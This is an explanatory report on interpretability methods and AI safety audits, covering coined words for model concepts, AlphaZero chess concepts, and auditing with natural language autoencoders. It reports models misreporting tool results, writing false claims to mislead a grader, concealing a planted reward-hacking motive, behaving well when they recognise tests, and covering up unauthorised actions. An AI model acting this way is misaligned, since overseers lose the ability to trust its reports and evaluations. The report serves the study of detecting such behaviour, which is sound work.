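In the first experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma, a small open model, for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. The ordinary model never met these limits on the test questions. When they replaced "ensure" in the instruction with a new word trained on answers of the right length, many more answers met the limits.

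The second experiment tested the diversity of Gemma's answers by having it repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten guesses 69 per cent of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). But Gemma almost always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20 per cent chance even with 100 guesses. A new word trained on varied answers greatly raised its chances.

In both cases, people taught the model a concept that already had an English name. In a third experiment, the concept came from the model. Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense then scored 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for those requested as "extremely not" good. The second kind of request tended to produce refusals, which Gemma often scored lowest.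 A person can learn something about Gemma's standard from this, but the difference is small, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone could use the word correctly.

### Asking the model what the word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to translate new words back into English. They trained new words for seven simple concepts, using examples but no definitions, and then asked the model, Gemma, to define them. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as "a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question".

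To test a definition, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured how far the model's behaviour moved from its usual level towards that of the training examples. They call this plug-in evaluation. A score of 0 means no change, and 100 per cent means that the behaviour matches the examples:

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
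| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The table is a rare direct measure of how much is lost when a new word is translated into familiar ones. A paragraph kept most of the new word's effect, while the best single synonym kept less than half on average. But the losses don't show that English lacked the words. "Uses 'like' often" would describe one of the concepts exactly, and the model didn't clearly mention this when it explained its own word. Another language model wrote the longer descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions, so some of the information may have come from Gemma's writing style rather than from what it said about the word.

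The test has a more serious weakness if the aim is human understanding, because a synonym can work on models without making sense to people. When the team asked Gemma for synonyms of an early new word for one-sentence answers, it offered "lack". Although this looked like a mistake, asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65 per cent of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. The word also worked on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median response fell from 37 sentences to 4.

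Hewitt and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms. Similarly, asking for an "unrivaled" answer produced more flattery. For a reader, "lack" may be worse than no word, because it looks familiar and suggests the wrong meaning. A definition can therefore pass the plug-in test without helping a person predict anything. The Jacobian lens could have the same problem, since a familiar token in its list may have effects that the token's English meaning doesn't suggest.

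One experiment in the follow-up came closer to a concept without a name. The researchers trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer, a property people have no intuitive sense of. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when the prompt contained the new word, compared with 28 per cent when it contained five examples instead. About 63 per cent of the answers were also short, so part of the word's meaning was probably brevity. People can use the word to request the property without being able to recognise it, so they gain control over the model's answers but little understanding of the property.

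### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from a study that coined no words at all. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters by example. They selected the concepts in four steps:

1. **Find hard positions.** They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
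2. **Find a direction.** AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. For each position, the researchers looked for a direction in its activations that consistently separated the continuation it preferred from those it rejected, using as few numbers as possible.
3. **Check that it can be taught.** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly showed the concept, and tested whether it then chose the right moves in new ones. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
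4. **Check that it is new.** They kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could rebuild its direction better than activations from human games could. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those left.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. With 12 or 16 puzzles in each test, the published percentages correspond to these results:

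| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four improved, together going from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The two tests used different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty, and no comparison group studied other positions. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero did include such a comparison, and training on random positions helped it much less than training on examples of the concept.

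One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before the lesson and two after it. In one of that concept's positions, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop. The advanced pawn weakens the opponent's king, which later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. Chess players have names for all these ideas. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant in a position, because it never learned human rules of thumb such as bringing the king to safety early.

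This evidence suggests that a superhuman system can have concepts that experts don't use but can learn, and that at least some of these combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Such combinations are less alien than Olah's prediction might suggest. However, the method kept only concepts that it could express as a single direction and teach to another network, and it discarded many that were already known or applied to only one position. We therefore can't infer what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, and a concept that no one could learn would probably have been filtered out before the grandmasters saw it.

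### Who checks what a new word means?

A coined word's meaning in the model can come to differ from its meaning to people. In the model, the word is a fixed list of numbers that has the same effect for every user until someone retrains the model. People learn the word from examples and descriptions, and two people may draw different conclusions from the same examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that successful words leave out a great deal of detail, because otherwise they would apply too rarely. A new word that many people adopt may therefore lose some of the precision it was coined to provide.

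The word can also have the wrong meaning from the start, because training picks up whatever separates the two sets of examples, as it does with a probe.

The last stage of the chess study suggests that an analyst can check a person's understanding of a word by giving them new cases, asking where the word applies, and comparing their answers with the model's. This measures precision directly, and the analyst can repeat it whenever the model changes or new people adopt the word. Researchers test neuron labels in much the same way.

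Someone also has to check the model's answers. A short program can count the words in a response, and people can judge whether it flatters them. In chess, a grandmaster's answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move, but anyone who doubts a move can play on from the position and see who wins. Gemma's version of "good" can be checked only against Gemma's own score. A person could learn to predict that score perfectly and still not know whether it reflects quality, politeness or a penalty for refusals.

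## Which explanations can a safety audit rely on?

A safety audit examines an AI model for hidden flaws, usually before its developer releases it. Auditors don't need to understand the whole model. They need answers to particular questions, and how precise an explanation has to be depends on the question. Most of their work falls into four tasks:

- suggesting what may be wrong with a model
- detecting a known property, such as lying, wherever it occurs
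- finding the cause of a behaviour that someone has already seen
- certifying that a flaw is absent

A wrong lead wastes only the time it takes to check. If one lead in ten holds up and each takes an hour to check, a discovery takes about ten hours of work, which is worthwhile if it reveals a dangerous flaw. A detector that runs on millions of conversations needs a known error rate, because nobody can check every alarm. A causal claim needs an experiment that changes the supposed cause. To claim that a flaw is absent, auditors need to know how often the method finds such flaws when they are present.

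### A model with a planted motive

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive. Such a model is called a model organism. Other researchers, who didn't know the motive, tried to find it. The motive concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit those mistakes.

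Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, to ones that could do harm, such as a dislike of answers that send people to a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor has to establish that the model knows its odd habits exploit errors in reward models, not just notice a habit such as adding chocolate to recipes.

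In the earlier experiments, Bricken and colleagues gave the task to AI agents equipped with a sparse dictionary. The agents could succeed when the dictionary was trained on the same data as the model organism, but they failed when its training text left out the documents about the fictional study. A dictionary gains an entry for a concept only if the entry helps reconstruct enough of its training activations. Generic text rarely mentions the errors of reward models, so a dictionary trained on it had no clear entry for the idea that connects the model organism's habits, though it had entries for single habits, including one for chocolate in recipes.

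The dictionary that did work may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating documents. Such a search would be of limited use in a real audit, because a flaw might come from very few documents, or from the model combining many harmless ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an NLA and a new dictionary on generic text only. The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no information about the original experiment. The auditor could prompt the model organism and, depending on the run, use the NLA, use the dictionary or search the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditor's reports using rules that two of the researchers had adjusted until its grades matched theirs on 22 reports.

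| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success in 12–15% of runs, against less than 3% without it | No reliable gain |
| First-stage documents only | No gain, since searching was enough | No reliable gain |
| Everything | More successes | No reliable gain |

The percentages come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the study. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the answer, and found some that called the behaviour a known bias of reward models. The NLA mainly helped the auditor link an odd habit to the motive behind it, and didn't help the auditor find many more habits.

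Auditors who could search only the first-stage documents did better than those who could search everything. Those with all the data assumed the flaw came from the later training and mostly looked there. The auditors limited to early documents often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost at once.

A success rate of 12 to 15 per cent is low, but an audit can be repeated. If ten runs were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be between 72 and 80 per cent. The developer would then have one or two correct reports and eight or nine that missed the motive, and would have to work out which to believe. That is acceptable if the reports are treated as suggestions and someone checks them.

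The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of free text over a fixed dictionary. The NLA's verbaliser, the part that writes the descriptions, started as a copy of the model organism, so it began with knowledge of the fictional study that the dictionary lacked. An activation may also have represented only chocolate, with the verbaliser adding the connection to reward models from that knowledge. An auditor could use the connection as a lead either way, but the description alone wouldn't show that the model was representing reward models while it wrote the recipe.

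### Replies in Russian

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release included flaws that nobody had planted. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation it switched to Russian, and the word "vodka" in the prompt seemed the obvious cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. They then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

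They examined five such conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions kept mentioning that language long before the model began to write in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to have inferred from very slight cues that the user's first language wasn't English.

This suggested a fault in the training data. If someone had translated non-English prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would have learned to guess the user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched for such examples and found them.

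The check was convincing because anyone can read the faulty examples without relying on the NLA. These examples make the proposed cause likely, and retraining the model without them would test that cause directly. An activation oracle, which answers questions about an activation, would have been less helpful at the start of this investigation because nobody had a reason to ask it whether the user seemed Russian.

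### An ignored tool result

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt told the model that users could not see the tool's output, but also that it should report results accurately. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later relied on that answer. Some descriptions mentioned deception and an incorrect result, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the conflict at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

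They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how internal features contribute to an output. The graph showed that an "ends in 91" feature became active while the model read the question, and an "ends in 92" feature became active while it read the tool's output. Both influenced the answer, but the "ends in 91" feature influenced it more.

The graph supports the claim about where 491 came from. It is much weaker evidence about intent, because a model that deliberately replaced the tool's result could also have used the answer it had calculated earlier. The conclusion that the model did not plan to deceive depends on the descriptions of earlier tokens not mentioning deception.

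Claims about a model's motives are hard to check even when its behaviour is easy to see. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. Anyone can find the false line in the output. According to the NLA explanation, the model was also thinking about a grader and meant the line to mislead the grader. This fits what the model did, but nothing in the model's written reasoning confirms it.

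### Predicting what a change would do

A claim about a cause is also a claim about what would have happened without it. If "vodka" had caused the Russian answer, removing the word should have prevented it. Activations may hold little information about what would have happened without a given cause.

Bazzani and Mossing tested this with 31 multiple-choice questions in one prompt. A black square marked the right option in the first 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen3-8B got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the misleading square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had caused the mistake. A language model then tried to distinguish these mistakes from ordinary ones, using the NLA's description of the activation at the last square. The language model's accuracy stopped improving early in the NLA's training, and a better NLA design didn't raise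 it much.

They also cite a comparison by Karvonen and colleagues in which the task was to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several techniques that read the model's activations, including NLAs, did no better than reading the transcript alone, which needs no access to the model's internals.

This result applies to only one kind of question, so it doesn't conflict with the success on the planted motive, where the auditor needed an idea that wasn't in the transcript. But when an auditor suspects a particular part of a prompt, the best test is usually to edit that part and run the model again, which takes a few minutes and measures the effect directly. Looking inside the model is more useful for deciding which edit to try, or for tracing a cause that isn't in the prompt, such as the faulty training examples.

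### Detecting a known property

Someone who already knows what to look for can collect examples and train a probe, so more elaborate methods have to outperform this quick, simple one. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team looks back on the sparse dictionaries it spent much of 2024 developing. The team had predicted that a classifier using only a few dictionary entries would work better on new kinds of data than an ordinary probe.

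The dictionary classifiers mostly did not generalise better. Absorption may be one reason, since an entry can miss cases that its name covers, as the "starts with S" entry missed "short". The prediction was still reasonable, because a probe for dangerous requests can learn to rely on anything that separates its training examples, including their length. If a classifier used only five named entries, a person could notice that one of them responded to long prompts and remove that entry.

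The team also had poor results when it used dictionaries to remove knowledge from a model. It still considers them a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, but when it is clear what to study, it recommends building a set of examples instead.

A simple method proved useful in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing safety tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, it misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from dictionaries did no better. The true rate may not be 8 per cent, because subtracting a direction can have side effects. The DeepMind team regards ruling these out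 as a core difficulty of such experiments.

NLAs can work as detectors too, but they are slow and their accuracy is harder to measure. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without disclosing this. Some descriptions of these passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the record as fake. But the scores varied so much between NLAs trained from different random starting points that the researchers didn't use this test to compare designs. A probe also always gives the same score for the same activation, whereas a verbaliser generates a new description each time.

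### Measuring test awareness

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the test reveals little about its behaviour in ordinary use. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but others may suspect one without writing it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for unwritten suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6.

They picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, obtained a description at each token, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. If at least one of the 50 descriptions did, they counted the response as test-aware. They applied this method to 16 evaluations, seven of the model's alignment and nine of its abilities, and to ordinary use for comparison.

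In ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the method flagged 2 of 50 conversations, and both turned out to be about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4 per cent as a rough background level. The measure exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Anthropic gives some of the individual figures:

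| Setting | Test awareness measured by the NLA |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% of problems |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | less than 1% |

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked how the measure responded to changes that should affect that belief. When they steered the model towards or away from test awareness, the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary use. For example, they turned a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment and wanted help with the result. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

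These checks support the measure as a way to compare one test with another. They don't show that it is calibrated, which would mean that a reading of 26 per cent corresponds to a 26 per cent belief, or to the model suspecting a test on 26 per cent of the problems. The number depends heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample. Suppose that each description independently has a 1 per cent chance of mentioning a test. The share of responses with at least one mention is then

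*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

where *n* is the number of descriptions. This gives 10 per cent for 10 descriptions, 39 per cent for 50 and 87 per cent for 200, although nothing about the model has changed.

The judge's mistakes also add up. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. If the other 3 per cent were all false alarms, and false alarms were equally common everywhere, the method would flag 78 per cent of all responses. It flagged fewer than 1 per cent on claude.ai, so false alarms must be far rarer in ordinary conversations. They could still be more common on exam questions, where the judge could easily confuse a description of the question's format with a statement that this is a test.

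The measure can also be too low. One evaluation gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. This was the only evaluation where the model often wrote that it suspected a test, and the NLA's figure for it was lower than the figure from the model's own words. If a suspicion takes up 20 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a sample of 50 tokens has less than a 30 per cent chance of including any of them. Even the descriptions of tokens right beside the model's statement did not mention a test.

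The readings could also reflect only how artificial a prompt looks, as Šekrst and Geld noted. This may not matter much for designing tests, because a developer choosing between two versions of a test could sensibly prefer the one with the lower reading, as long as the sampling is the same for both.

It takes less work to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the NLA: the question could prompt the model to look for clues it hadn't considered while answering, and a deceptive model might lie. They expect the verbaliser to be more honest because training rewards it for describing the activation fully, but this is untested.

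### What finding nothing is worth

When a method finds nothing, the result is only as informative as the method is sensitive. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden motive. A method that finds such motives 13 per cent of the time, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The chance that the model has a hidden motive is now

*(0.1 × 0.87) / (0.1 × 0.87 + 0.9) ≈ 0.088*

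The audit has lowered the probability from 10 per cent to 8.8 per cent. A method that found 99 per cent of such motives would have lowered it to about 0.1 per cent.

Ten unsuccessful runs with the weaker method would lower the probability to 2.7 per cent if the runs missed things independently. Their misses often aren't independent, though, because an incomplete vocabulary misses the same things every time. For example, if a dictionary has no entry for the errors of reward models, repeating the run will not reveal that concept.

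The choice of layer can hide a flaw in the same way. The NLA that revealed the planted motive read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits but never mentioned reward models. An auditor with only a later-layer NLA would have seen clear descriptions of the chocolate but no sign of the motive. An auditor could easily have chosen the later layer, since the same researchers used that depth in their general evaluations of NLAs.

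Some flaws may be hard to find with any method that relies on a model's ability to put its activations into words. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't describe its own trigger even though mathematical analysis of its internals can detect it. They call this concern speculative and haven't found it to be a barrier in their audits so far. But an audit that missed a backdoor for this reason would give the same result as an audit of a model without one.

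Auditors can estimate a method's sensitivity by planting flaws and measuring what share of them it finds. They can then make a limited claim, such as "This method finds 80 per cent of planted motives, and it found none in this model at these layers with these prompts." The estimate applies to real flaws only if they are about as easy to find as planted ones, and nobody knows whether they are.

A safety audit could rely on an incomplete explanation if the effect of the unexplained part had a small enough proven bound. Suppose an analyst has explained part of what determines a model's output on some set of inputs, and this part always scores a safe answer at least 5 points above a dangerous one. If she can prove that the unexplained part never shifts the difference by more than 2 points, the model will always score the safe answer higher on those inputs. If she can prove only that the shift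 is at most 8 points, she can't rule out that the dangerous answer will score higher. An average such as FVE can't serve as this kind of bound.

The compact proofs described earlier take this approach, but only for very small networks, and even a guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy allows mistakes on almost one input in twenty. A proof also needs an exact definition of the flaw and of the inputs it covers. Such a definition is easy to write for "returns the largest of four numbers" but much harder for "deceives the user", and a proof that uses the wrong definition could reassure an auditor about a dangerous model.

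### Why two laboratories changed course

The two best-known industrial teams in the field have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, saying it was disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, both its own and other people's. Dictionaries still had substantial errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Networks also often compensate when an analyst disables a part, so disabling it may not show what it normally does.

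The team's other reason was that it had been measuring the wrong thing. It had spent months lowering the reconstruction error of its dictionaries without knowing how low the error had to be for any practical purpose. It now judges methods by their results on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems, such as finding a planted motive, that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and moves to more complex ones only if those fail. It also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that very capable AI will arrive in two to five years.

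Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but fail on a model that deceives strategically.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026: over the past year, the team has turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

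Another reason is that investigators now have real incidents to examine. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and what led to its decision. These are questions about causes, and investigators can often make progress on them without understanding the rest of the model.

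Neither team argues that the more ambitious work should end. DeepMind's team calls it one bet among several and can't rule out that it would succeed with more time. Anthropic's team continues basic research on how models think and generalise. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that planning research around its expected impact drives people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps, which could substantially reduce the risks from AI.

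Newer evidence also suggests that the goal may be closer than it seemed in 2025. Much of the DeepMind team's disappointment was with dictionaries, which may be unnecessary if Cammarata is right that most neurons are already readable. He reports results similar to those for Qwen3-32B in models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3. These results are preliminary, and readable neurons alone would not explain a whole model.

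The best safety argument for continuing ambitious work is that the practical methods don't show that a flaw is absent. They can suggest flaws, detect known ones and help to trace causes, but to rule out a flaw, an auditor needs some account of everything the explanation omits. DeepMind's team asks that ambitious work prove useful on practical tasks too, and ruling out flaws could be one such task. Researchers could receive a mix of flawed and sound models, without knowing which are which, and try to clear as many sound ones as possible without passing a flawed one.

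### Choosing a method

| Method | Question it can help to answer | Typical failure | Check required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or description of a unit | What activates this unit? | It fits only the strongest examples | Test it on near misses and on other kinds of text |
| Probe | Is a known property present here? | It detects something that usually accompanies the property | Test cases where the two come apart, and measure false alarms |
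| Sparse dictionary | What might be here that nobody has thought of? | It has no entry for the concept | Train other dictionaries, and test findings on the original model |
| Attribution graph | Which internal steps could have led to this output? | It describes a substitute model and leaves some influence unexplained | Change the same steps in the original model |
| NLA | What might the model be representing at this token? | It contains false details or misses the concept | Look for recurring themes, then confirm them by another method |
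| Editing the prompt | Does this part of the prompt cause the behaviour? | The edit changes more than one thing | Try several edits, each with a single change |
| Searching the training data | Where did the behaviour come from? | The search covers the wrong stage of training | Retrain without the suspected examples |
| Proof or error bound | Can this happen on any of these inputs? | The guarantee is too weak, or the definition misses the real flaw | Examine the definition and the range of inputs |
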